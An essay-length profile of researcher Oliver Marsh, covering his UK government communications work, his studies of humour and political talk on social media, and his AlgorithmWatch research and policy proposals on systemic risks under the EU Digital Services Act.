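# Oliver Marsh: career and research on online platforms and AI chatbots

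## Education, government posts, AlgorithmWatch and the move to Demos

Oliver Marsh is a British researcher who studies how online platforms and, more recently, AI chatbots affect politics and public debate. He has been a civil servant in London and an analyst for several think tanks. In 2023 he joined AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit in Berlin and Zurich that researches and campaigns on the social effects of algorithms and AI, but he has since left. He joined the London think tank Demos as Associate Director (Digital Policy) in November 2026, according to its staff page *Oliver Marsh* (2017, updated 26 November 2026). That month he also joined a committee that advises Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, on false information online.

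Marsh studied Natural Sciences and History and Philosophy of Science at Cambridge, then took a PhD at University College London (UCL). *Oliver Marsh*, his speaker profile for the May 2024 re:publica digital conference in Berlin, places the PhD in the sociology of social media. In *New audits for the greatest benefits possible*, an AlgorithmWatch interview marking his arrival there, Marsh said it was about reason and emotion online. He is still an Honorary Research Associate in UCL's Department of Science and Technology Studies. Demos, AlgorithmWatch and re:publica do not give the year of either degree.

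His connection with Demos goes back to 2017, when the think tank published three blog posts by him on online political debate. They appeared between 23 May and 22 June, on either side of that year's general election. It is not clear whether he was on the staff. The re:publica profile lists Demos among the organisations he served as an "independent expert", though that may refer to later work.

### Government posts

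After his doctorate Marsh went into government. He told AlgorithmWatch that he helped set up the Rapid Response Unit in 10 Downing Street, the Prime Minister's office, and Demos calls him a founding member. The unit in fact spanned Downing Street and the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the rest of government. The Cabinet Office launched it as a pilot in April 2018, and that July the head of the government's communication service introduced it to the public in *Alex Aiken introduces the Rapid Response Unit*. Its analysts, data scientists and media specialists were to monitor news and social media round the clock, warn departments about stories that were gaining attention, and check how well the government's own information was doing.

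In Aiken's two main examples, the unit did much more than monitor. After the air strikes on Syria in 2018, people who searched for news of them found what Aiken called "alt-news" sources, and no British government information in the first 15 pages of Google results. The unit showed official material to people whose search terms suggested a leaning, such as "false flag", and raised that material's Google ranking from below 200 to first place within hours. The second example was a series of articles reporting that London's murder rate had overtaken New York's. Aiken objected to selective use of data and an alarmist tone rather than to a false figure, and the unit responded with social media content to "rebalance the narrative", a much looser aim than countering disinformation.

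Powerbase's *Rapid Response Unit*, a page on a campaigners' wiki, cites a January 2019 press report that the unit had a staff of five, with four senior officials working part-time. The same page lists Marsh as a former Senior Data Analyst and Stakeholder Lead, but Demos does not use that title, so it is best treated as unconfirmed. Tobitt (2019) reported in *Government’s ‘fake news unit’ secures funding to continue battle against disinformation online* that ministers had judged the pilot a success and would keep the unit going.

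The best evidence of what Marsh did there is a training handout. Marsh (2020), in *FACT*, gave government communicators a routine whose initials make up the title:

1. *Find:* monitor online news and public social media posts constantly for stories that promote false or misleading content.
2. *Assess:* work out how many people are engaging with a story and whether a response is appropriate, then alert press offices and special advisers with a recommendation.
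3. *Create:* write a press line, a post or a video that promotes official information, or reuse an existing one.
4. *Target:* push that content to the people most at risk, with paid advertising if need be.

The surviving copy dates from May 2020, but its sample searches still have Theresa May as Prime Minister, so Marsh probably wrote them before she left office in July 2019.

Much of the handout is about how easily officials can misread data. Marsh explains that a "trending" search is one that has jumped since the day before, so "Brexit" would seldom trend in a country that was always searching for it. Google Trends shows volumes only relative to a benchmark, so the unit used "Brexit" as the benchmark and took notice when a government topic exceeded it. He remarks that officials concentrated on Twitter for no clear reason, although Facebook had more users and a different mix of subjects.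 For search strings, he says the task determines whether it is worse to collect a lot of irrelevant material or to miss a lot of relevant material. Anyone analysing Facebook comments was to respect people's privacy and not quote them directly.

The handout was part of Accelerate, a programme to teach digital skills to government communicators. Demos describes Marsh as the first Accelerate Digital Teaching Fellow in the Cabinet Office. The programme grew out of a 2017 audit that found departments short of digital knowledge. Government Communication Service's *GCS Accelerate*, a review of the programme's first year, reports more than 500 courses, briefings and visits. It thanks Marsh among the members "past and present" of the programme's management office but does not mention the fellowship. The review describes courses in 2020 as still to come, so his work there dates from 2019 at the latest.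 The two jobs involved similar work and may have overlapped. A government text, preserved as Information Professionals Association's *UK’s Rapid Response Unit*, announced that the unit and Accelerate would together train Whitehall in the FACT model, beginning with departments' heads of news.

### The dispute over the unit's monitoring

The government disbanded the Rapid Response Unit in August 2022. Five months later, the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch published *Inside Whitehall’s Ministry of Truth* (2023), which accused the unit and several others of recording political dissent under the guise of countering misinformation. The group relied on freedom of information requests and on public figures' requests for the data that government held about them. It found that the unit had put the Conservative MP David Davis in a "vaccine hesitancy" report for arguing that vaccine passports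 were discriminatory. In an update on the Delta variant, officials included the then mayor of Greater Manchester Andy Burnham's opposition to local lockdowns. They also circulated a *Spectator* article in which the Oxford professor Carl Heneghan questioned the "rule of six" on gatherings, and pressed the health department to attack the *Daily Mail* over its coverage of Covid modelling.

According to the Law Gazette, the barrister Gavin Millar KC concluded in a legal commentary for the report that in many of the cases it covered, the interference with free expression was "likely to have been unlawful". His main point was that the state had not given its legal basis for acting. The commentary was a legal opinion written for a campaign, not a court ruling.

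The UK government replied in June 2023 with its *Fact Sheet on the CDU and RRU*, which also covers the Counter Disinformation Unit, a separate team first set up in the culture and digital department. The government said the Rapid Response Unit was "essentially like a digital cuttings service" and that it used only public sources, kept no dossiers, named individuals only as examples of how the media were covering a topic, and "never had any contact with social media companies".

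The last of these claims is hard to reconcile with what the government had said earlier. In March 2020, the Cabinet Office said that the unit had been working with social media companies to identify and block "false narratives", as UKAuthority reported in *Cabinet Office creates team to combat online disinformation on coronavirus*. Big Brother Watch's *Ministry of Truth Freedom of Information Requests* (2023) includes released papers under a heading about the unit demanding that Facebook remove British posts. The description of the unit as a cuttings service also doesn't fit Aiken's Syria example or Marsh's handout, which refers colleagues to the Rapid Response Unit when they need paid advertising quickly. Banerjee, writing for the unit in *How we are fighting the spread of false coronavirus information online*, said it was identifying and resolving up to 70 incidents a week, which would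 take more than collecting cuttings.

Both sides accept that the unit's summaries included criticism by named public figures, but they disagree about whether this was surveillance of dissent or ordinary press monitoring. Placing an MP's argument about civil liberties under a heading like "vaccine hesitancy" weakens the government's case.

Marsh's part in this is unknown. Big Brother Watch does not name him in its announcement, its examples come mostly from the pandemic, and no profile shows whether he was still in the unit by then. He did write down a method for officials to monitor public posts and judge which stories mislead, but the handout leaves open how they should tell a misleading story from an unwelcome one.

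### Data adequacy, consultancy and a compressed record

Marsh also served as Head of EU Data Adequacy at the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, personal data may flow freely to a country outside the EU only if the European Commission has decided that the country's protection is "adequate", meaning essentially equivalent to the EU's own. Otherwise, each company or public body sending data must provide its own safeguards, usually standard contract clauses. The Commission adopted adequacy decisions for the United Kingdom in June 2021, after Brexit, and can suspend or withdraw them if British law diverges too far from the EU standard.

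Marsh told AlgorithmWatch only that he had worked on how the GDPR functions after Brexit. Powerbase places this job after his time in the Rapid Response Unit, but none of his profiles dates it, so it is unclear whether he held it before, during or after the work on the 2021 decisions.

Marsh then worked on online harms for outside organisations. He names CASM Technology, a British firm that analyses social media data; the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation; and the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, the former Prime Minister's policy organisation. He also founded The Data Skills Consultancy. These jobs are also undated. The only dated item is a September 2023 Demos study of how people talk about poverty online, which Marsh wrote with three co-authors.

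Marsh's speaker biographies omit parts of his career. AlgorithmWatch's *Dr. Oliver Marsh* and *Oliver Marsh*, from the privacy and data protection conference CPDP, both say he worked on "platform and data governance as an official in Downing Street". That phrase counts his DCMS post on data transfers as part of the Prime Minister's office and omits his Cabinet Office fellowship. Both biographies also leave out the Tony Blair Institute and the consultancy. The 2024 re:publica profile lists DCMS and Downing Street separately. Of these organisations, only Demos gives the title of the adequacy post.

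### AlgorithmWatch and the Digital Services Act

AlgorithmWatch hired Marsh to lead "Auditing Algorithms for Systemic Risks", a project funded by the Alfred Landecker Foundation, which supports work on democracy, antisemitism and the memory of the Holocaust. In his welcome interview, he mentions that a legal deadline of 25 August 2023 has passed and that February 2024 is still to come, so the interview took place between those dates.

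The deadline was part of the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 EU law that sets duties for online services. Almost everything Marsh did at AlgorithmWatch relates to this law. It applies to all kinds of online intermediaries, but its heaviest duties fall on very large platforms and search engines, those with more than 45 million users in the EU. Under Article 34, these companies must assess the systemic risks that arise from the design, functioning and use of their services, at least once a year and before they launch features likely to have a critical effect. The law lists the areas to assess, including illegal content, fundamental rights, elections, public health and the protection of minors, but does not define "systemic risk". Article 35 requires the companies to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find, such as changing a recommender system or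 how they moderate content. Under Article 37, they must also pay for a yearly audit by an independent firm.

Article 40 of the DSA covers researchers' access to platform data. A researcher who wants internal company data applies to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the DSA. The data must be used to study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them, and the researcher must show, among other things, independence from commercial interests, a disclosed source of funding and the means to keep the data secure. If the coordinator in the country where the company has its EU base approves the application, it sends the company a formal request. Qualifying researchers can request data that is already public on a platform directly from the company, which is a simpler process.

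Marsh's aims for the project followed from the gaps in this scheme. He told AlgorithmWatch that many questions remained about what makes a risk systemic and how to measure it, and that he hoped to work out what a good audit would look like. He also planned to use his background in social media research to see how the DSA could protect elections, especially the 2024 European Parliament elections. He said that after years of studying what goes wrong on platforms, he was glad to be trying to prevent it.

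By early 2024 Marsh's aims were more practical. In the Alfred Landecker Foundation's *Europe's Digital Services Act*, he proposed to use the law's new rights, including by requesting data from Microsoft on its Bing chatbot, and to press for changes where those rights failed. His team would also collect examples of possible systemic risks and help other researchers use the law. He was already disappointed with the law's start, because national coordinators were due to take up their powers on 17 February but he had heard that Germany's would not have them until April at the earliest. European elections were only months away.

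In that interview, Marsh said he was "a little sceptical" that floods of fake posts trick people into changing their vote, because he thought the idea risked patronising voters and ignoring their real concerns. He also stressed that the DSA requires companies to run their businesses responsibly but, except for illegal material, does not tell them what content they may host. This approach differs from that of his former government unit, which picked out misleading stories one by one and answered them.

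Marsh took on a larger role, as Head of Tech Research, between May 2024 and the 2025 re:publica conference. re:publica introduced him as project lead at the first event, and its page *Oliver Marsh* gives the new title for the second. AlgorithmWatch's welcome interview now carries the later title under his name, which can mislead, because the text calls him head of the project. In the new role he led the organisation's research and partnerships on the DSA and on the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. He was also responsible for building the research into AlgorithmWatch's campaigning and advocacy, and his findings from these years come from an organisation that was also arguing for particular policies.

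### November 2026

At Demos, Marsh works on what the think tank calls "Resilient Information Ecosystems", which includes the effects and governance of AI and digital platforms. Demos also lists him as a Policy Fellow at the Royal Academy of Engineering and a faculty member at the London College of Political Technology. The exact date he left AlgorithmWatch is not on record.

Marsh sits on Ofcom's Online Information Advisory Committee. Ofcom's *Register of disclosable interests* (2024), in the version of 19 November 2026, lists him as a member, but as a "Fellow of Demos" rather than an associate director. Another member, Will Moy, is a trustee of Demos. Online Information Advisory Committee (2026), the committee's first report, notes that members serve as individuals and not for any organisation. According to Demos, Marsh became a member in November 2026; the register gives neither a start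 date nor a term. Four earlier members hold three-year appointments that run to April 2028.

Section 152 of the Online Safety Act 2023, the UK's main law on internet services, requires Ofcom to have the committee. The committee may advise Ofcom on how online services should deal with disinformation and misinformation, on the use of Ofcom's power to demand transparency reports about such content, and on Ofcom's work to improve the public's media literacy. It cannot give orders to companies. When Ofcom set up the committee, it said that its own role would not involve decisions about particular posts or accounts (Ofcom, 2025).

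Ministers first proposed Ofcom's committee on disinformation and misinformation in 2021, alongside powers over content that was legal but harmful to adults. They dropped those powers in late 2022 but kept the committee. In *Disinformation and misinformation must remain the primary focus of Ofcom’s Committee*, the fact-checking charity Full Fact objected that Ofcom had then narrowed the terms of reference as well. A November 2024 version had said that the committee's work was "not limited" to what the Act sets out, and Ofcom removed that latitude. Full Fact thought the remaining scope was too small to cover health misinformation or the false stories that spread during the riots of summer 2024.

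The committee is more cautious. In its report of 13 October 2026, published before Marsh joined, it warned that overreacting to disinformation and misinformation might be a greater threat than they are. It took its definitions of both terms from the government's 2023 fact sheet on the Rapid Response Unit.

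## Studies of how people talk online, 2013 to 2023

For most of the decade before he joined AlgorithmWatch, Marsh worked with posts, comments, likes and page rules that anyone could see on a website. He first studied how people talked about science. After a Cambridge master's dissertation on the physicist Richard Feynman and the astronomer Carl Sagan as mythological figures, he was due to start a PhD at UCL in September 2013 on enthusiasm for science in social media.

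He also did stand-up comedy, and that summer he wrote about combining the two. Marsh (2013), in *A funny thing happened on the way to the lab*, a post on the London School of Economics' Impact blog, argued that jokes about science are hard to write because the audience has to follow both the science and the joke. He also had doubts about the format, because one expert on stage and a crowd laughing together looked to him like the old style of science communication, in which the public's role is to be impressed. The post draws on his own performances and presents no data. Academics had written so little on the subject that Riesch (2014) gave the post a paragraph in a journal article, *Why did the proton cross the road?*.

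### Emotion and the meaning of science

Three years into his PhD, Marsh was studying four online communities. *Le Geek, C'est Clique?* (Marsh, 2016), the abstract of a conference talk, lists them as the Facebook page *I Fucking Love Science* (IFLScience), the reddit group r/EverythingScience, and the forums of the webcomic XKCD and of the Skeptics' Society, an American group that promotes scientific scrutiny of unusual claims. He wanted to know how people there worked out what "science" meant and what made someone a "science person".

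Marsh found he needed two sets of ideas. Users often argued over whether a discussion was properly scientific, which sociologists of science already had tools to study. Thomas Gieryn had described how scientists draw a boundary around their field, and Brian Wynne how experts and lay people dispute each other's knowledge. These tools were less suited to in-jokes, memes and the labels users gave themselves, so Marsh turned to research on fans of television and science fiction for those, particularly Henry Jenkins's work on how fans make meanings together and Nancy Baym's on the standing they gain from what they know and how well they perform.

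He argued that making meanings of science can be an emotional act as well as a matter of definition. Demos is probably referring to this when it says that his PhD was about how emotion and rationality intersect online, although that description is much broader than a study of four groups of science enthusiasts. The talk presented work in progress, and the finished thesis may have taken the argument further.

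### Jokes on reddit and Facebook

The abstract also says that a site's technical features affect who takes part in a conversation and how. Marsh developed this point in *People seem to really enjoy the mix of humour and intelligence* (2016), a commentary for the *Journal of Science Communication*. He asked how a website's "technical infrastructure" affects the role of humour in talk about science. He used the term to mean page layout, how the site selects what appears on the page, and the buttons users can click.

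He began with reddit, a forum of more than 9,000 "subreddits", each with its own topic and manners. The two biggest general science subreddits at the end of 2015 were r/science, with 9.9 million subscribers, and r/askscience, with 7 million. Both told users to be specific, stay on topic, avoid personal and medical stories, and use peer-reviewed literature where possible, and both strongly discouraged jokes.

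Marsh used the "meta" discussions, where moderators and users debate the rules, to check whether the users wanted to sound like professionals. Most comments about the no-jokes rule supported it. The users worried about how long it would take to find the science among the jokes, but they didn't think that jokes and expertise were incompatible. Many said that an occasional joke improved a discussion, and that some jokes appeared without anyone reporting them.

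This worry comes from the way reddit ranks comments. Users vote comments up or down, and by default the site puts those with the most upvotes at the top, where many more people read them. Jokes attract upvotes, and an upvote for being funny counts the same as an upvote for being right, so a few good jokes in a busy thread can push a careful answer to the bottom of the page. Marsh interprets the ban on jokes as a correction to the ranking system, one that even users who enjoy jokes have a reason to support.

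Because the meta discussions are harder to find than the rules, he thought a newcomer might see only a page without jokes and assume that it is for experts, which could change who joins in. He left that for further research. Under his project's ethical rules, he could not quote any reddit or Facebook discussion, a restriction much like the one in his later government handout. That protects users, but readers have to trust his summary of the meta discussions, for which he gives no counts.

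IFLScience, by contrast, welcomed humour. Elise Andrew founded the page in March 2012, while she was a biology undergraduate. By December 2015 it had more than 23 million likes, while *New Scientist* and *Scientific American* each had fewer than 3 million. Andrew attributed its success to the mix of humour and intelligence that gave Marsh his title.

On Facebook, comments under a post appeared in chronological order, so a popular joke did not push a serious remark down the page. An algorithm filled each user's home page with updates from friends and from pages they followed. If someone liked or commented on an IFLScience post, there was a small chance that it would appear on the home pages of friends who did not follow IFLScience, and the chance was higher if they shared it. If they "tagged" a friend by name, Facebook sent that friend a notification. A joke could therefore help to bring new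 readers to the page instead of competing with information for space, as it did on reddit.

Marsh then used data from these buttons. He examined the 158 posts that IFLScience made in March 2015 and counted 24 as humorous, using a broad definition. The humorous posts averaged 128,000 likes, compared with 95,000 for all posts, and took six of the top 21 places, nearly twice their share of the total. They also did better on shares, comments and tags. The comments under them were shorter, averaging 5.99 words compared with 7.96, but he gave this little weight because pictures of cute animals had the same effect.

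He found more when he divided the humorous posts by what they linked to. Some were plain science jokes, such as a T-shirt reading "3.14% of sailors are pi-rates". Others put a funny headline on an informative article, for example one about parasitic shrimp. The rest mocked people who reject the scientific consensus in controversies such as those over vaccination and creationism. The order of the three groups changed with the measure:

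| Measure | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | Jokes | Mockery | Informative articles |
| Words per comment | Mockery | Informative articles | Jokes |
| People tagged per comment | Jokes | Informative articles | Mockery |

Plain jokes got the most likes but the shortest comments. Marsh suggested that each button records a different kind of engagement. Likes may show how humour builds an audience, but if informative posts regularly get fewer likes, fewer people will see them. The longer comments under mockery could reflect real discussion or a group uniting against outsiders. Riesch had already warned of the second possibility, because a joke that needs special knowledge separates people who understand it from those who don't.

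The Facebook results rest on little data, and Marsh offered them as questions for discussion. They cover only one month, when posts about female scientists for International Women's Day dominated. With 24 posts in three groups, each group averages eight, so one very popular post could change the groups' ranking, and Marsh does not say how large the differences between groups were. Long comments are also not always thoughtful, and the longest in his data consisted of the digits of pi. The data would show almost nothing of the conversations people had elsewhere after reading a post.

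Facebook also changed one of his measures before the article came out. In February 2016 it expanded the like button into six reactions, including "angry" and "sad". Marsh added a note asking whether the new reactions might bring negative posts the sort of attention that likes had brought funny ones.

His argument about reddit has some later support. Kaiser, Fähnrich and Heintz, in *Ups and downs on r/science*, analysed 694,147 posts from 2007 to 2018 and found that reddit's upvoting features increased the attention that sources and topics received. They did not test his explanation of the no-jokes rule, but their result fits the mechanism behind it. Marsh concluded more broadly that emotion and information online both depend on "quite mundane technical details of clicking buttons and arranging lists". The DSA's requirement that companies assess risks from the design of their services rests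 on a similar assumption.

### Activists and bots in the 2017 election

Marsh moved from science to politics in his three election-time blog posts for Demos, *Taking Back Ctrl*, *Positive Online Debate: A Rough Guide* and *Activists, Not Bots: An Analysis of #VoteLabour Tweeters*. The last title attributes the hashtag to campaigners rather than automated accounts.

Labour's strength on Twitter had attracted suspicion. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute analysed more than 1.3 million tweets from the first week of May. Oxford University's *Labour dominating Twitter conversation in UK election campaign, says study* (2017) reported that #VoteLabour and #JezzWeCan were doing better than #VoteTory and #StrongAndStable. A later memo, *Social Media and News Sources during the 2017 UK General Election*, found that automated accounts were producing more of the traffic than before and that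 more of the automation used Labour-related hashtags, though the party might not have been responsible for it. The *Telegraph* reported that bots were flooding Twitter with messages supporting the Labour leader Jeremy Corbyn and opposing Theresa May.

No test at the time could reliably distinguish whether these accounts were activists or bots. *Reporting on a new age of digital astroturfing*, from First Draft, which was helping newsrooms check online rumours during the election, shows the difficulty. It applied the Oxford institute's threshold for a suspiciously busy account, an average of more than 50 tweets a day, to random samples of 5,000 accounts that had mentioned Corbyn and 5,000 that had mentioned May in the last two weeks of the campaign. Almost 7% of the Corbyn sample passed the threshold, and these accounts posted more than 19% of the mentions. In the May sample, more than 10%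 passed it and posted 22% of the mentions. The busy accounts in both samples leaned towards Labour, and #VoteLabour was among the hashtags used most by those that mentioned May.

First Draft's figures do not establish its conclusion that automated accounts had pushed pro-Corbyn messages "to a concerning degree". First Draft acknowledged that the threshold catches some prolific journalists, and it would also catch a committed party member who retweets all day in the last week of a campaign. More than three quarters of the busy accounts' tweets were retweets, as one would expect from either a bot or an activist. Many of the accounts followed one another, which First Draft took as a sign of a network, but supporters of the same party do that anyway. Only 2% had the kind of name the *Telegraph* had described, with eight digits at the end, although Twitter's search tool may have left out some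 of the most spam-like accounts.

Marsh's explanation is therefore at least as plausible as the *Telegraph*'s. But it also has a problem, because some real people lend their accounts to automated campaigns, and those accounts are then used by both an activist and a bot.

### Listening to talk about poverty

*How people talk about poverty and hardship online* (2023), by Ellen Judson, Courtney Stephenson, Sophia Knight and Marsh, applied similar methods to a subject on which the speakers' circumstances matter much more. Demos called it a "social media listening exploration". Social media listening means collecting public posts on a subject and seeing what comes up in them, without asking anyone questions.

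The study is probably the "successful prototype in 2023" that the Joseph Rowntree Foundation (JRF), a British charity concerned with poverty, mentions in *The power of online conversations with Demos*. JRF wanted this kind of research because it thinks the usual ways of consulting people in poverty are often "extractive" and tend to confirm what charities already believe. People who post for their own reasons may raise something that a survey's designers didn't think to ask about. JRF then planned to check these conversations regularly with Demos, and to track trends and seasonal changes over a longer period.

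This argument has some merit, but listening isn't obviously less extractive than asking, because people who write about their debts on a forum have not agreed to take part in research. The bigger problem is that people who post about poverty may not be poor. Bose, Lupo and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the stats*, compared US counties and found that the amount of poverty-related talk on social media had no relation to how poor a county was, although people's own perception of poverty did rise with actual poverty. This result is about American counties rather than individuals, so it cannot show who wrote the posts in the Demos study. It does mean that researchers should not assume that the places where people talk most about hardship have the most of it.

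Collections of political posts, however large, also leave out people who stay silent. Lewis (2025), in *Social media and democratic deliberation*, linked a nationally representative UK survey to respondents' Twitter accounts and found that those who discussed politics there had more extreme political views and feelings than those who did not. Drawing on a separate Facebook experiment, Lewis argues that people withdraw from contentious discussions when the group holds contrasting opinions. Marsh's #VoteLabour study could at best describe the people who used the hashtag, who were a poor guide to Labour voters in general.

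Posts are also weak evidence of their effect on readers. Lewis found from 4 million tweets that British politicians had used more emotive language over time and that it brought them more engagement, but engagement does not show that readers were persuaded. The research on humour in advertising that Riesch reviewed found that jokes increase attention and make people like the source, but had mixed results on whether they persuade anyone. Marsh's counts of likes and comments could not show how IFLScience's posts affected readers. To find out, he would have needed to ask the readers or run an experiment, and he would have needed Facebook's own records to study the many people who read without clicking anything.

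## Case reviews and policy proposals on systemic risks

At AlgorithmWatch, Marsh moved from describing conversations on platforms to examining when a problem on a platform becomes a "systemic risk" under the DSA. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains that EU financial law and the AI Act both define the term explicitly, while the DSA only gives a non-exhaustive list of risk areas.

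PPC Land's *Systemic risk*, a trade-press explainer, distinguishes a single illegal post, which is a matter for moderators, from the systemic risk that a platform's recommender system, advertising auction and page design will together spread such posts at scale. This distinction leaves open how large the scale must be and how serious the effects must be.

Companies need to know what counts as a "systemic risk", and so do researchers, whose access to the companies' internal data depends on it. *The Great Data Standoff* (2025) warns that the breadth of the term can make this data harder to request.

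AlgorithmWatch first tried to fill the gap in 2023, while companies were preparing their first risk assessments. *How to define platforms' systemic risks to democracy*, by AlgorithmWatch's senior scientific adviser Michele Loi, introduced a method that the organisation would use as a benchmark for judging those assessments. Loi aimed only to find out whether anyone could identify some elements of the risk that a service creates for freedom of speech and media pluralism.

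### The 2024 case review

Marsh started from examples instead. *Researching Systemic Risks under the Digital Services Act* (Marsh, 2024) describes a "risk repository" of more than 30 real cases, which AlgorithmWatch compiled with Loi's help. Each case involved at least one very large platform or search engine, could affect people in the EU, and seemed to fall into an area listed in Article 34.

The team picked seven "grey area" cases from these. The cases had features that people often treat as signs of a systemic risk, such as large scale, repetition or a close link to the design of the service. They also raised questions about the quality of the evidence, conflicts between risks, or the point at which a risk becomes systemic.

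| Grey-area case | Service | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fake audio of a party leader in the Slovak election | Facebook, Instagram | Press reports and a fact-check |
| Search results full of books with Covid misinformation | Amazon | Tests of search results in France and Belgium |
| Wrong answers about German and Swiss elections | Bing's chatbot | A study published by AlgorithmWatch |
| A post urging transgender people to kill themselves | Facebook | A ruling by Meta's Oversight Board |
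| Word filters and heavy removal of content | TikTok | Press reports and criticism of its handling of the Gaza war |
| Effects on well-being, polarisation and outrage | X | A study of 252 US users |
| The return of political advertising | X | Press criticism and a privacy complaint |

AlgorithmWatch asked outside experts to choose cases, argue for and against calling each one evidence of a systemic risk, then weigh the arguments and explain their conclusion. Five experts sent full written replies. Marsh also took cases to three events in April and May 2024: a roundtable for civil society groups, the CPDP conference and re:publica. In June, at a Global Network Initiative forum, company representatives joined a workshop on a hypothetical case drawn from the repository.

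Marsh warns that the five replies "should not, at present, be seen as widely representative". They came largely from civil society groups, and he planned to bring in more academics. Many of the discussions were confidential, so he merged the views he heard, and readers cannot tell whether most of the experts held a given opinion or only one did.

### Fake audio in the Slovak election

According to the study's annex, fake audio clips circulated on Facebook and Instagram during Slovakia's 2023 election. They purported to record Michal Šimečka, the leader of the Progressive Slovakia party, and the journalist Monika Tódová discussing how to rig the vote, partly by buying votes from the Roma minority. Meta left the clips up, and fact-checkers labelled them after a local partner had taken some hours to verify that they were fake. *Wired* reported a possible loophole in Meta's policy, which mentioned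 video but not audio.

Marsh does not report how any expert judged this case, but the arguments he collected apply to it. It could be called systemic because the DSA covers "foreseeable" negative effects on elections as well as actual ones, and a recording of a party leader plotting fraud could clearly do harm. The law also requires companies to consider how their terms and conditions influence a risk. If Meta's policy did leave out audio, the same gap would exist in every other European election until Meta closed it. The experts generally accepted this kind of reasoning, which treats a specific case as a "window" onto a broader problem.

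Participants also often asked whether a company had passed up a simple and fairly uncontroversial fix. In this case, Meta could have added audio to its policy. They tended to see failure to make such a fix as clearer evidence of a breach than any argument about whether the risk was "systemic enough", but Marsh points out that it doesn't settle whether the risk was systemic.

The annex offers no evidence that the clips changed any votes, and some of the experts wanted to see a real or probable effect outside the platform. Fact-checkers did respond, so one could also say the system worked, but slowly. A rule that removed suspect recordings before anyone had checked them would sometimes remove a genuine leak, which voters have good reason to hear. A deepfake of a politician can also be classed as a risk to elections, human dignity or freedom of expression, or as gender-based violence, and the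 choice may change the conclusion.

The alleged gap in the policy is the best reason to call the case systemic. Without that gap, the clips look like a serious incident that Meta handled too slowly.

### Where the experts disagreed

Conflicts between rights caused much of the disagreement. Most of the risks in Article 34 give companies reason to restrict content, while the risk to freedom of expression gives them reason not to. Marsh found little in the DSA on how to balance them. Some participants wanted each company to set out its own balance and keep to it consistently. Others thought the possible harm to individuals and society was too severe to leave that choice to companies.

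The experts also disagreed about whether a risk must have a demonstrable real-world effect. Some called this an unrealistically high bar, especially since the law requires an assessment of risks, not impacts. Others saw value in a framework common in human rights work, which weighs how severe and probable a harm is, how many people it affects, and whether it can be undone. Critics replied that these categories are hard to apply to new features. Participants mostly rejected a stricter idea borrowed from finance, that a systemic risk must affect several platforms at once.

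Marsh gives arguments for and against common metrics. If every company measured a risk the same way, regulators could compare platforms, follow changes over time, and more easily catch a company that had designed its assessment to get a favourable result. But companies might focus on the metric and neglect the harm, and regulators might give more attention to risks that are easy to measure. In his example, a company can measure how accurately it detects election disinformation much more easily than how disinformation affects voting, though the effect on voting matters more.

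He concluded that these disagreements need not stop research. Outside researchers do not have to agree, because they do not make enforcement decisions, and their different approaches often complemented one another. A definition that demanded proof of causation or precise probabilities could exclude useful methods.

He thought the greater obstacle was that researchers did not know which risks companies had already assessed, how they had assessed them, or what evidence regulators wanted. Marsh calculated that in late 2025 researchers would only be seeing the second round of published risk assessments, which companies had written in 2024. He was right about the timing. On 2 December 2025, Scott (2025) reported in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* that the second round was due in the coming weeks.

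Marsh therefore asked the Commission and national coordinators for more detailed and regular information about risk assessments, a clearer structure for working with researchers, and an explanation of how the meaning of "systemic risk" would develop. He also wanted outsiders to have more chances to comment between the yearly reports, so that the reports could improve faster.

His conclusion suits the people he consulted, since a broad concept gives researchers more grounds for requesting data and they do not have to comply with a vague duty themselves. Marsh deliberately left aside what different definitions would mean for companies and regulators, including legal certainty and the danger that someone could stretch a term like "public security" for political ends. He also admits that the lack of a definition adds to researchers' practical difficulties, because they can't predict which data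 requests will qualify.

### The dual-track proposal

Marsh and Loi then proposed separating research from compliance, to keep the concept broad for researchers while making enforcement more predictable. *A Dual Track Approach to Systemic Risks ensures flexibility and transparency* (Marsh and Loi, 2025) summarises the proposal. The latest version of the summary is dated 12 May 2025, but Marsh was already referring to the proposal in April.

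In the research track, regulators considering applications for data would interpret "systemic risk" broadly, as would funders. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, a Commission research body, and the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national coordinators, would help collect the resulting methods and evidence and publicly assess their quality. They would build a record of good practice without naming one method as the best.

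In the compliance track, the Commission and the national coordinators would decide whether a company's risk assessment was good enough, using a clearer and more standardised procedure than they do now. Companies could still choose their own methods and metrics, but they would have to justify them against the work collected in the research track. Outsiders could also use that work to challenge a company's conclusions.

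Suppose a video platform concluded that it posed little risk to an election because it had removed most of the false posts that users reported. If the collection included good studies of what the platform recommended to new users, the regulator could ask why the company hadn't done something similar. The company would have to explain, and its explanation might be convincing. The common standard would apply to how companies defend their assessments, while the choice of measurements would stay open.

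The weak point is the phrase "good enough", because even with a fixed procedure, somebody has to decide which studies are sound and when a company's reasons are adequate. The body that chooses what goes into the collection would also gain influence over compliance.

A different version of the idea came up on 28 March 2025 at a workshop of the DSA Observatory, a research project in Amsterdam. Jóźwiak's *The DSA's Systemic Risk Framework* describes a suggested "dual track" that would keep the concept of systemic risk broad for data access but use narrower benchmarks for companies' assessments. Participants asked how anyone could turn such broad categories into meaningful benchmarks, and whether narrowing the concept so early would limit the law. Marsh and Loi's version largely avoids these objections because it does not require companies to meet the same benchmarks, but it also gives companies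 less certainty about whether their assessments will pass.

### The submission to the EU

In April 2025, the Board and the Commission invited AlgorithmWatch to contribute to their first report on systemic risks. The response, which Marsh published in *Risks come not just from technology* (2025), argued that risks also come from companies' attitudes and a lack of transparency around enforcement.

He wrote that many systemic risks stem from the internal priorities and practices of large technology firms. He added that recent contact with company representatives suggested some firms were growing unwilling to do more than what they considered basic compliance, "or even to comply at all". He named no companies, but Jóźwiak reported similar concerns from the March workshop, where participants noted that Meta and X were contesting their obligations.

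It is less clear how a regulator could act on a company's unwillingness, because Article 34 concerns risks that arise from a service's design, functioning or use. The unwillingness would have to show up in something like the company's moderation or the enforcement of its rules. But Article 35 mentions reinforcing internal processes and resources, which gives Marsh's point some basis in the law.

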